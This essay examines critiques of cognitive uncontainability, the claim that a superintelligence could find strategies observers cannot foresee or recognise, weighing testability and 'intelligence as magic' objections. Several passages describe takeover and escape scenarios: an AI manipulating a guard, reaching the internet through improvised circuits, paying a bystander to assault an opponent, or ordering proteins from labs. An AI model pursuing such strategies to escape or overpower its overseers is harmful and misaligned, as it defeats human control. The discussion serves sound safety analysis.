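# Critiques of cognitive uncontainability: is it untestable, and does it treat intelligence as magic?

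## What cognitive uncontainability claims and why its defenders believe it

In AI safety research, an agent is cognitively uncontainable if it has options in some domain that an observer cannot imagine or search through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the term in 2015. The agent is usually a superintelligence, a system much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. People facing an uncontainable system could not list everything it might do and prepare for each item. The term does not refer to physically confining the agent.

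Critics call cognitive uncontainability untestable, and some complain that it treats intelligence as a kind of magic. Judging either charge requires care because the name covers at least three claims, and evidence that would settle the weakest does little to settle the strongest.

### A character smarter than its author

The idea began as a problem in fiction, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge ran into early. Vinge's *Bookworm, Run!* (1966) is about a chimpanzee with an artificially amplified mind, and the obvious sequel was a story about the first amplified human. Vinge tried something like it on John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, which had published the chimpanzee story. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recalled the letter in a 1987 collection, in a passage that opens Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, and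 concluded that a writer should keep supermen offstage or else show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

Yudkowsky later stated this point as a law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author who knew how a much smarter character would reason would already be that smart. Writers can cheat by planting the tools for a solution some chapters early, setting only puzzles that the character can solve, and decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These techniques make the character faster and luckier, but they can't supply an idea that the author was unable to have, and Yudkowsky's claim about machines is about such ideas.

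Yudkowsky described the claim on Arbital, a website that aimed to be a better Wikipedia, with a page for each concept and a path through the pages to suit each reader. Andreev (2018), the site's co-founder and programmer, reports in *Arbital postmortem* that work began in January 2015, that MIRI got a private test version at the end of that year, and that the project in its first form ended in 2017. The entry on cognitive uncontainability is dated 1 July 2015, so Yudkowsky wrote it when the site had practically no other users. The discussion forum LessWrong took over the public pages in February 2025. Some of them are little more than notes, and sometimes give only a single sentence in place of a full argument.

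### Three claims under one name

The most modest claim, made in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, at least in domains complicated enough to rule out perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves.

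In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) presents this reasoning as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. The proof is limited in scope. One reader commented under the Arbital entry that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and get every move right. The principle therefore has to specify prediction without machine aid, as the entry does, and presumably within a time limit. The proof also rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. To measure unpredictability, Yampolskiy proposes Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs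 before and after an event, and suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Nobody has a scale for measuring that gap, so the rule can't yet be used to calculate surprise.

A larger difficulty is that Yampolskiy treats unpredictability and cognitive uncontainability as the same thing, but a choice can be unpredictable even when every option is known. When Deep Blue opens a game as White, it has twenty legal moves, and an opponent can list them all without having any idea which one it will play.

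Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, defines uncontainability as the condition in which we cannot hold all of an agent's possibilities in our minds, so some of its options are out of view. In chess, an observer can list the moves but not the plans, because there are too many combinations to survey. A superior intellect is the classic source of uncontainability, but Yudkowsky allows that an agent less intelligent than a human overall could also be uncontainable if it searches a region that humans handle badly. *Rich domain* describes a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program with little or no intelligence that breeds designs by random variation and selection, was meant to design a clock circuit and wired its transistors into a radio instead. Such surprises are fairly common, and they usually make sense afterwards.

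In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent knows facts that the observer lacks and uses them to build a strategy that the observer would not expect to work even after seeing it in full. The observer gives the strategy a low probability of reaching its goal, and raises that estimate only after learning the missing facts.

If an AI merely has options that people overlooked, a reviewer can check its plans before anyone carries them out. That remedy fails if the strong version is true and the reviewer cannot tell a harmless plan from a harmful one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay listing reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that humans could not inspect such an AI's output and determine whether its effects would be good, because the output would pass through a huge and only partly understood world before having its real effects.

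### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's usual example of the strong version is cooling a house. The observer lives in the tenth, eleventh or thirteenth century, depending on the text. Someone from the tenth century would fully understand the problem and could suggest sensible solutions, such as building the house in a cooler place or running a stream through the living room.

Now suppose we hand over an exact drawing of an air conditioner, without running the machine or explaining it. A motor drives a compressor, which heats a gas by squeezing it. The hot gas flows through a coil outside the house, gives up heat to the outdoor air and condenses into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where the pressure is much lower. There it boils, drawing heat out of the room. The gas returns to the compressor and the cycle starts again.

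To expect cold air from this drawing, the observer would have to know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it. They would also need to know that a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, that some fluids boil well below room temperature at pressures a machine can produce, and that electricity can turn a motor. People in the tenth century knew that water cools things as it evaporates, so the drawing would not be wholly foreign to them, but nothing they knew connects the pump with the cold. The one effect they might guess correctly is that a machine full of moving parts gets hot, which would lead them to expect heat instead of cold air.

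The observer in the example is no less intelligent than the engineer who drew the plan; they differ only in what they know. After seeing the machine run, or spending an afternoon learning about pressure, the tenth-century observer will agree that it works. The definition covers only whether someone can recognize in advance that a plan would work, which leaves open whether any useful idea would remain beyond human understanding after a patient explanation. The failure also does not depend on the observer's imagination, since even someone who thought of the exact blueprint would have no reason to build it.

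### Rich domains

Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain it acts in. *Rich domain* sets two conditions for a domain to count as rich, both relative to the observer's intelligence. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for the observer to find all the best ones, and what is known about how the domain works must not let the observer easily set absolute bounds on what can happen in it.

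Tic-tac-toe, taken as pure logic, meets neither condition. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a child can learn never to lose, so even a perfect player can only draw against that child. Chess on the board is far too large for anyone to search, but its rules fix exactly what can happen. A strong program can surprise its opponent only within those rules, and no sequence of moves will bring a bishop onto a square of the other colour.

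When the same game is played in a room against a human opponent, the rules no longer limit the ways to win. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the other options. A player could annoy the opponent, offer them candy or money, drug their drink, swap the pieces while they look away, or tamper with the cameras so that they seem to have cheated. In the most exotic example, a program makes badly designed circuits act as a radio and uses it to reach the internet. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that gets online in a similar way and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. *Rich domain* therefore ranks real-world tic-tac-toe above Go played as pure logic, and ranks the human brain, the internet and the real world higher still.

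Yudkowsky points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows for certain that it will not reach out and knock over the board. For the novice, the program is uncontainable within the game but easily containable outside it. Cognitive uncontainability is therefore a relation between an agent, an observer and a domain, and calling an AI uncontainable without specifying the observer and the domain is shorthand at best.

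Sheer size does not make a domain rich. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds the requirement that extra computing power should yield improvements, large or small, on the best solution so far. Where the landscape is a flat valley around one unreachable peak, an advanced agent might do no better than a human. A padlock with a trillion combinations, and no give in the mechanism to hint that a guess is close, presents a landscape of that kind: a genius turning the dials does as badly as a fool. (The genius might of course telephone the locksmith, but then the problem is no longer about dials.)

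Arbital uses the general proposition that nearly all real problems sit in rich domains to set a minimum probability. It holds that we should give any superintelligence at least a 1/3 chance of being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle", an imagined system that only reports whether a mathematical statement has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory.

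The one-third figure is a minimum for how unsure people should be, and the entry doesn't derive it. It is also milder than the entry's title, since someone who thought a given superintelligence more likely containable than not could accept it. But a one-in-three chance that the safety plan has left out the decisive option is disastrous for an engineer, and Yudkowsky appears to have been writing for engineers. *Rich domain* similarly advises designers to assume that a smarter intelligence could find the tiniest loophole in their reasoning, and to flag every place where they rely on a domain being narrow. This advice can be a sound precaution even for someone who doubts the claim about the world behind it.

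The proposition is based on the idea that most things in the world are entangled with many others, so an agent with any influence has more than it seems to have. The entry's own notes contain a good objection. A pebble thrown on Earth tugs at the Moon, but as far as anyone can see, no agent could do anything useful with the tug. An effect becomes an option only for an agent that can control it. Assessing the proposition would therefore require knowing how much of the world's entanglement an agent could control, which the notes do not discuss.

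### Two arguments for the strong claim

Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for strong uncontainability from Arbital. One starts from domains that are complicated and poorly understood, such as human psychology, which has many unknown pathways and where the exploits found so far have often been surprising. MIRI's essay cites optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and the afterimages that follow a strong stimulus as signs of how oddly brains can behave. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at logical tic-tac-toe, but that in a domain as complicated and poorly understood as the human mind, one should expect to lose to "magic". He uses the word there to mean a strategy that works within natural law but through regularities unknown to the loser, as the air conditioner does.

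The argument shows that "I can see no way to manipulate this guard" does not imply "there is no way to manipulate this guard", but it does not show that a way exists. An afterimage proves that a bright light leaves a trace in the visual system, which is much weaker than showing that a string of words could make a guard unlock a door. Our ignorance of the brain is not evidence that such words exist. A poorly understood domain may contain many exploits or few, and we can only find out which by studying it.

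The other argument is an induction from history. People in the tenth century could not have set bounds on what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were biologically *Homo sapiens*. Every age has had a picture of how the world works, and later technology has relied on things missing from that picture. It would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. And if a thousand years could produce such a gap between people with the same brains, the gap between us and something with a better brain ought to be wider.

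That last step is the doubtful one. Arbital classes the historical gap as an ability advantage that derives from a cognitive advantage, but the air conditioner depended on much more than thought. From the seventeenth century on, Robert Boyle and later experimenters trapped gases in vessels and measured them to work out how pressure, volume and temperature are related. The compressor required workshops that could bore an accurate cylinder, the motor required decades of experiments with currents and magnets, and modern refrigerants required a chemical industry. All of this took thought, but it also took failed trials, instruments, trade and the labour of many people. It is hard to see how a tenth-century thinker, however gifted, could have reached the same facts by reflection alone.

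History supports the view that people with several more centuries of experiment and industry to draw on will have options that others cannot recognise. But Yudkowsky needs to show that a better thinker with roughly our current evidence would have such options too. Comparing people from different centuries holds brains constant and varies nearly everything else, so it is a poor way to find out what better brains would do.

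Defenders reply that a superintelligence built today would start with today's libraries and factories, so it would not have to repeat the thousand years. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky pictures one that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and gets proteins back by post. It might also need far fewer experiments than people do. The essay points out that the theoretical ceiling on learning from evidence is very high, since each bit of information that an observer could not already predict can eliminate up to half of the probability spread over the rival hypotheses. At that rate, twenty bits would single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. This is a serious reply, but the ceiling limits only what a perfect reasoner can learn from an observation once somebody has made it, and a truly unrecognisable strategy may well depend partly on facts that nobody has yet observed.

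Another passage in the essay is in tension with the induction. To explain why humans may fail to make AI safe at the first attempt, Yudkowsky remarks that science usually has unlimited time and retries. If so, people in the twentieth century were ahead of those in the tenth partly because of the many attempts made in between. A machine that needed new facts on that scale would have to run the trials itself or find a way around them, and the historical record doesn't show how far intelligence can replace trials. The record better supports the more modest conclusion that people have been poor judges of how much they don't know, which is reason enough to distrust a confident ceiling on what a smarter agent could do.

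### What the defenders do not claim

Failing to find the limit of an agent's abilities doesn't show that there is no limit. The Arbital entries don't claim that a superintelligence would be omnipotent, and they include arguments both for and against strong uncontainability. One argument against it is that well-tested chemistry is unlikely to be overturned. The entries also don't claim that any agent is uncontainable in every domain. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, as long as play is really confined to the nine squares.

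They also reject the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer who grows less sure of an agent's exact actions but more sure of their result. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew that it would try to win. Other writers go much further. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and who thinks that knowing its makers' values would reveal much about the world it built.

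Observers might even learn something without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose explorers found a giant alien machine. They could guess from its metal pipes that the builders wanted a part that keeps its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they wanted to move electrical power efficiently, whatever the power was for. The example is persuasive, but it depends on knowledge the explorers share with the builders. A visitor from the tenth century would understand the pipes but not the cables. The more strongly uncontainable an agent is, the less of its work an observer can interpret this way, and the more the observer has to rely on having seen the agent succeed before.

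## The objection that the claim cannot be tested

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no track record to check. Anyone who says that such a system would win by means we cannot foresee is asking people to believe this in advance while refusing to name the means. Critics find this suspicious, because a forecast that leaves out the method seems to fit almost anything that might happen.

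### Swapping "intelligence" for "magic"

The sharpest version of the objection uses an argument Yudkowsky once made against other people. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky attacked the idea that intelligence is explained by calling it an "emergent phenomenon", meaning that it arises from the interaction of many simple parts. Yudkowsky argued that the label excludes almost nothing, because everything larger than a quark arises from smaller parts, and that learning that intelligence is emergent lets a person make no new predictions about minds. Yudkowsky suggested testing for this kind of empty word by deleting it from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence has lost anything.

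In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, copied Yudkowsky's text almost word for word but replaced "emergence" with "intelligence". One of his examples is the claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. The prediction stays the same if the reference to intelligence is deleted. Another is the claim that a superhuman intelligence could use the internet to get hold of physical manipulators and more computing power. Kruel rewrites it as a claim about "superhuman magic" and asks whether the reader now expects anything different. A reader who does not must conclude that the word "intelligence" stood in for an explanation of how the AI would do these things.

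Kruel accepted saying that a machine is thinking about how to sort a list if the speaker can name the sorting algorithm, because the algorithm can then be judged on its merits. He objected to offering "intelligence" as an explanation without any such detail. This objection applies more strongly to cognitive uncontainability than to most claims about AI, since its defenders admit that they cannot supply the details. In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel compared the word to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. According to Ron Moore, who had written for the series, the writers typed "tech" wherever the plot needed a technical solution, and science consultants filled in the jargon later. Kruel granted that "intelligence" explains a little, as "technology" does, but denied that anyone could use so vague a concept to estimate how likely or how large an AI's advantage is.

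After MIRI published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan made a simpler demand, writing "I'll believe it when I see it" in Econlib's *My Superintelligence Skepticism*. In the book, Yudkowsky and another economist, Robin Hanson, argue over whether a single AI could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Caplan grants that we can imagine someone who keeps making himself smarter until lesser minds no longer understand him. But he considers observation a better guide than imagination, and says clever adults do not seem to grow cleverer with time, even those who study intelligence for a living. He adds that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

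The people Caplan observed are a poor sample because they could not rewrite their own brains, whereas the imagined AI does roughly that to its program. A process that levels off may also do so before or after people lose track of it. Still, Caplan concedes more to the claim than Kruel does. Caplan accepts that there would be something to observe and treats superintelligence as a definite prediction that lacks support, while Kruel doubts that talk of intelligence predicts anything at all.

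Three founders of the AI company Mechanize renewed the charge in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly object to the book's account of what AIs will want, which is a separate question from what strategies AIs might find, but one of their standards applies to both. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence, but they ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems. They call a theory with no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the book's method to theology because it reasons in long chains about ideal, enormously powerful beings that do not exist.

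Cognitive uncontainability does fairly well by this standard. Because it is relative to an observer and a domain, it has consequences for systems that people can study today, such as a chess program facing a novice or an evolutionary algorithm whose designs an engineer has to read. These cases don't show how far the pattern extends, and the forecasts that worry people are about an agent acting in the whole world.

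The LessWrong user S.K. answered the Mechanize essay point by point. Barnett and colleagues had observed that people rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replied that no AI then in existence could take over or survive without people, so none would have gained anything by trying. This may well be true, but it defends the theory by making the available evidence irrelevant, which is the habit Barnett and colleagues were objecting to.

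### Fast cheetahs and clever generals

The LessWrong writer Yvain replied to Kruel by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast rules out other reasons for winning, such as a head start, lazy rivals or cheating. In the same way, saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out greater numbers, luck or better weapons. The cheetah's muscles and metabolism could explain its speed, and Lee's synapses could perhaps explain his tactics, but a useful explanation doesn't have to start with the lowest-level causes, just as a history of the First World War doesn't have to describe the electrons in Gavrilo Princip's brain.

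"Intelligence" is not as empty as "magic", because crediting an AI's expected victory to its intelligence implies a testable prediction. A person who does so predicts that the AI would still win without more money, more allies or better equipment than its opponent. Someone who credits the equipment predicts that it wouldn't, and the two could settle the matter by giving both sides equal equipment.

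We can time the cheetah with a stopwatch and forecast its winning margin in a later race, but no instrument measures how much a given amount of intelligence helps against a guard, a market or an army. Yvain's reply therefore doesn't answer Kruel's complaint about the size of the advantage. Better measurement could help. *Emergence Spirals*, published eighteen years after the Yudkowsky essay it criticizes, proposes ways to quantify emergence, and a good measure would give that word some of the content Yudkowsky found lacking. A good measure of intelligence could do the same for "intelligence".

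Another commenter noticed that the result of Kruel's exercise depends on the choice of sentences. The sentence about nanotechnology already names the winning method, so deleting the word "intelligence" loses nothing. Deleting it does lose something from the claim that the AI will use its intelligence to take over the world by doing something totally unforeseeable. Nearly all of the countless things we cannot foresee would be useless to an AI seeking power. Picking out the few that would work takes some kind of ability, and we need a name for it.

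This reply bears more directly on uncontainability than the other replies to Kruel, because its revised sentence nearly states the claim. The reply uses "intelligence" to mean specifically the ability to find rare successful options among many worthless ones, and an agent that is better at this should get better results. But the revised sentence also assumes that successful options exist. If no option available to an AI would let it take over the world, even the best possible search would not find one.

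### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky had already argued that such beliefs are predictions about results. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. The weak player can only guess that each man will make whatever move looks best, so believing that Kasparov is the stronger player doesn't change the guesses. It does change the forecast of how the game will end, and a vast number of possible final positions would count against the belief. The stronger the belief, the more probability the weak player puts on a win for Kasparov. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city by a friend who knows the way. The passenger can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive.

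Arbital has a thought experiment that completely separates the two forecasts. Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. This forecast is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the twenty moves will happen, so moves you give a 5% probability will happen 5% of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses each move by drawing at random from your forecast for Deep Blue. With twenty moves at 5% each, this is equivalent to rolling a twenty-sided die.

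You now have the same forecast of the next move for both players, but different forecasts of who will win. You expect to lose to Deep Blue, while anyone who knows a little chess expects to beat RandomBlue. If every turn offered twenty legal moves, RandomBlue's chance of matching Deep Blue's choices for forty moves in a row would be one in 20^40, or roughly one in 10^52.

An observer can assign the same probabilities to two players' moves but expect opposite results, because the calculation connecting the two is too large for any human to do. Given the opponent's replies, an observer with unlimited computing power could multiply the probabilities along every possible line of play and add up the lines that end in a win. The total would be the same for both players, because the move probabilities are the same. The observer would then notice that the 5% figures imply that Deep Blue plays badly,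 and would correct them. Without that calculation, our belief that Deep Blue will win has to be separate from our beliefs about its moves. We base it on what the program is trying to do and how well it has done before.

You should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways depending on which player made it. Suppose that, from what you know of chess, you give move x a 60% chance and move z only 1%, and z is played. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so it must have rated z above x and every other move. Since you thought x was the best move, Deep Blue's search has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays z, the move is just an unlikely random draw, so you have no reason to think better of z, and your prospects have improved.

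So Kruel was wrong to suggest that believing a machine is intelligent gives someone no new expectations. Someone who thinks Deep Blue is intelligent and someone who thinks it moves at random expect different results, and playing some games would show who is right. But this answers the objection only for Vingean uncertainty, the claim about results. RandomBlue shows that superior skill can be tested even when its moves are unpredictable. The observer could have listed every possible move in advance, so the example offers no evidence that a superior player would win by something the observer could not have imagined.

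Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* thought that Yudkowsky had made too much of the pattern in which unpredictable steps lead to a predictable result. One pointed out that a pinball follows an incalculable path and still ends up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. A later commenter had a good answer. We can work out where the ball will finish from the odds of each bounce, but we could not work out who will win a chess game from the odds of each of Kasparov's moves unless we also knew that he was trying to win. A thermostat set to 20°C is a harder case. We can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat does aim at a result, yet it is simpler than we are. Unpredictable steps with a predictable result are therefore not enough to show a superior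 mind. We also have to know that the steps surprise us because the agent chooses well, and not merely because its surroundings keep changing.

### Luck and skill

A record of victories can also be misleading evidence of skill. A commenter under *The Futility of Intelligence* imagined a general who wins four apparently even battles, explains afterwards how he did it, and concludes that he is a genius. A general with no special skill has a one-in-two chance of winning each battle and a one-in-sixteen chance of winning all four, so about six in a hundred such generals would have the same record. They would no doubt have similar explanations for it.

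How much four victories should impress us depends on how common we thought military genius was beforehand. Assume for simplicity that a truly skilled general always wins. Four victories are then sixteen times as likely from skill as from luck, and by Bayes's rule we multiply our earlier odds by sixteen. If skill and luck seemed equally likely, the odds become 16 to 1, which makes the probability of skill 16/17, or about 94%. But if only one general in a hundred is truly skilled, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99, which makes the probability about 14%.

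If skilled generals win only four even battles out of five, which is more realistic, the two figures fall to about 87% and 6%. Even if skilled generals always win, an observer who initially puts the chance of skill at one in a hundred needs to see eleven straight victories to become more than 95% confident.

Other evidence is easier to get. The commenters suggested asking other generals what they thought of the tactics, looking at results in wargames, and checking the accounts for strokes of luck, such as a meteorite landing on the enemy's headquarters. Better still, the general could write down detailed predictions before the battle, because luck rarely makes a detailed prediction come true, while almost anyone can explain a victory afterwards. One commenter drew a comparison with investment companies, which launch many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the survivors. Anecdotes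 about ingenious machines have a similar weakness. People retell the story of the clock circuit that turned into a radio, but hardly anyone counts the runs in which an algorithm produced nothing interesting.

Even a long record of victories shows only that the general is good at battles. The commenter who invented him suspected that chess and war share little useful knowledge, and that people too readily infer a general gift for winning from success in one field. Yvain replied that a dog would learn nothing from hearing Clausewitz's *On War*, and would be just as hopeless at chess, mathematics and cooking. Humans did not evolve a separate faculty for submarine tactics, Yvain argued, so something general must explain why we beat dogs at all of these. This is a fair argument for general ability, but it does not establish that a machine could be as far above us as we are above dogs, an inference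 Kruel refused to make.

### What a fair test would need

To find out whether one agent is more skilled than another, we need to know its goal before the trial, have a score that both sides accept, and run enough trials to make luck an unlikely explanation. Chess meets these conditions because the players want to win, the rules determine who has won, and games are easy to repeat.

Of these, the goal is the easiest to overlook. An observer who infers an agent's goal from whatever the agent brings about will find that it always succeeds. By that method, even a pinball that rolls into a hole has achieved its goal. Arbital does allow observers to infer a goal from an agent's past results, if some compact description covers them, and then to predict similar results. This is legitimate because the next result can prove the guess wrong.

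Uncontainability requires a more elaborate test, because an agent that wins by familiar means is not evidence for it. Before the trial, the observers would have to list every way they thought the agent might succeed, and judges would then check whether the method it used was on the list. To test strong uncontainability, experimenters could show the observers complete plans, some from the agent and some plausible duds, and ask how likely each was to work before carrying any of them out. If the observers gave the agent's plans a 10% chance on average and most of them worked, that would be good evidence that the agent had strategies its observers could not recognise. If the observers could tell the working plans from the duds, the strong claim would be false for that agent, those observers and that domain.

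Researchers can run this experiment with any system that outperforms its observers at some task, so they don't need a superintelligence. Testing the claim for the whole world is harder, because an attempt to seize power might happen only once, and responsible experimenters will choose domains where the system's success does no damage. The testability objection therefore fails against uncontainability as a general idea, but it still largely applies to the particular forecast that matters most to Yudkowsky.

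### Is it true by definition?

Some versions of the claim cannot be refuted because they are true by definition. Arbital's law that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors is one of them. If "smarter" means "finds better moves than you can", then you cannot find all of those moves first. No experiment could refute this, just as no race could refute the statement that you cannot keep up with a faster runner. But that statement doesn't tell you how far behind you will finish. The definition likewise leaves open the empirical questions of whether anyone will build such an agent, how much better its moves could be than the best we know, and whether the improvements would matter.

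Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and so would be just as smart. His proof has the same limitation. Even if every step holds, a person might predict all of the decisions but one. A club player may foresee most of Kasparov's moves, since many are obvious recaptures, and still lose to the one that came as a surprise. The proof doesn't establish how common the surprises would be, whether they would affect the outcome, or where they would occur. The definition only requires a superintelligence to be smarter than people overall, so a person could still match its every choice in some field.

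The step from making the same decisions to being equally smart is also doubtful. A person can predict decisions from long acquaintance as well as by working through a program by hand. A clerk who has served a judge for twenty years may foresee almost every ruling without being nearly as good a lawyer. Yampolskiy could reply that the clerk will fail on a truly novel case, and that a superintelligence would meet or create many of those. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how often novel cases arise, which the proof does not cover.

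Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That would follow only if safety required knowing the AI's exact actions in advance, and often it does not. The novice at the chessboard, for example, was sure that the program would not knock over the board. Yampolskiy's own survey also includes Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some processes whose details can be predicted only by running them are predictable at a coarser level of description. A guarantee of safety might need only coarse prediction, though nobody has shown how to obtain such a guarantee for a superintelligence acting in a rich domain.

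Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to make another impossibility argument. A procedure that could decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something unsafe could also decide whether any program eventually halts, and no procedure can do that. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied that engineers need to check only particular programs, not every possible program, and can design those programs to be easy to check.

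### Untestable claims on both sides

Some defenders reply that the objection applies equally to their opponents. Two forecasters might agree about everything that people will observe until a superintelligence arrives, but one expects it to win by strategies that nobody foresaw, and the other expects human foresight to be good enough. No observation before it arrives can favour one forecast over the other. How testable a forecast is therefore depends on which rival it is compared with. Expecting capable, goal-directed AI was a risky prediction compared with the view that it would never come, but not compared with the view that it would come and humans would manage it.

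The defenders are right about these two forecasters, but the symmetry does not hold for every pair of opposing claims. One example would prove the statement "there is a strategy that would get past this guard and that the guard would not recognise", but no number of failed attempts could disprove it, because the next might succeed. That same example would refute the denial, so on Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim should be open to refutation, the sceptic who flatly denies the statement is being the better scientist, although possibly a mistaken one. Defenders can make their own claim refutable by adding numbers. For example, they might predict that a certain system, given ten attempts against trained guards, will get past them at least three times by methods that the guards had rated hopeless.

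Whether a claim is untestable in principle depends partly on how its defenders treat evidence against it. Strong uncontainability can be abused to dismiss such evidence. If we could not recognise a winning strategy when we saw one, any apparent failure by the AI might be a step in a deeper plan. A defender who explains away every failure this way makes the claim compatible with all possible observations, and Kruel's comparison with magic would then be fair.

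The objection is much weaker against a claim that cannot be tested yet than against one that can never be tested. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in 1758, but he died in 1742 and could not check his forecast. It was definite enough for others to check, and astronomers saw the comet on time. Many claims about superintelligence cannot be tested yet because the system they describe doesn't exist. They are usually less definite than Halley's, which is a reason to make them more precise but not evidence that they are false.

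An untestable claim is more suspicious when someone holds it with great confidence. Halley had some grounds for confidence, because Newton's mechanics had passed other tests and the comet had appeared at similar intervals before. Critics ask for comparable evidence from people who are nearly certain that a superintelligence would defeat us. They argue that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be so sure should be able to make some unusual predictions about the AI that comes before it. The usual reply is that the danger comes from not knowing how such systems would work, so we should expect few exact predictions. That explains the shortage, but it also makes near certainty hard to justify. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident of a win without knowing the moves because they had watched the program play. A forecaster who has neither the moves nor a record of comparable games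 has less reason for confidence, and could reasonably accept Arbital's one-in-three minimum but not 99%.

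## Chollet's objection that intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that Yudkowsky's side misunderstands intelligence. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. Chollet thought that people who expect this treat intelligence as a "superpower" that a brain can have by itself. In his view, what a mind can do depends on the problems it faces and on its body, society and tools.

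If Chollet is right, a lone AI with a superior mind would have far fewer surprising options than Yudkowsky supposes, though Chollet's essay does not mention cognitive uncontainability by name. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in December 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

### Why a lone mind might achieve little

Chollet argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, which he takes to show that no problem-solver beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are, and an AI would likewise be better than people at something in particular and worse at other things.

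Chollet argues that a mind also needs a suitable body and upbringing. A human brain comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, so he asks whether a newborn's brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He adds that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or human behaviour. He compares improving only an AI's brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the rest of the line.

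His third argument is about people with very high IQs. Chollet writes that if the brain were the limiting factor, such people would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. Someone equally gifted born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. For Chollet, the environment limits what people achieve, and a better brain in the same environment would achieve little more.

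Finally, Chollet argues that most human intelligence sits outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. No individual could build a human-level AI alone, and he infers that no such AI could build its successor alone either. This is his most damaging premise for uncontainability, because unrecognisable strategies such as the air conditioner took a civilisation to develop, and a new AI would share its civilisation with the people trying to foresee its moves.

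### Humans as chimpanzees see them

Chollet complained that his opponents credit intelligence with "almost supernatural capabilities". Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He then used the air conditioner example, this time with an observer from 1517, and said that the "fancy term" for the observer's position is strong cognitive uncontainability and the metaphorical term is "magic".

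The air conditioner example supports Chollet's view at least as well as Yudkowsky's, because it compares people with equal brains in different civilisations, and Chollet says intelligence lies in the civilisation. Yudkowsky therefore needs his other comparison, the "similar but much larger gap" between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains do differ.

He uses the chimpanzees mainly as a counterexample. They too depend on their bodies and their environment, and even the cleverest of them have never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. So a mind can depend on its surroundings and still do vastly more with them than another mind does. Anyone who argues that a superhuman mind could achieve little has to explain why the same argument does not equally prove that humans can achieve little more than chimpanzees, and several of Chollet's premises fail this test.

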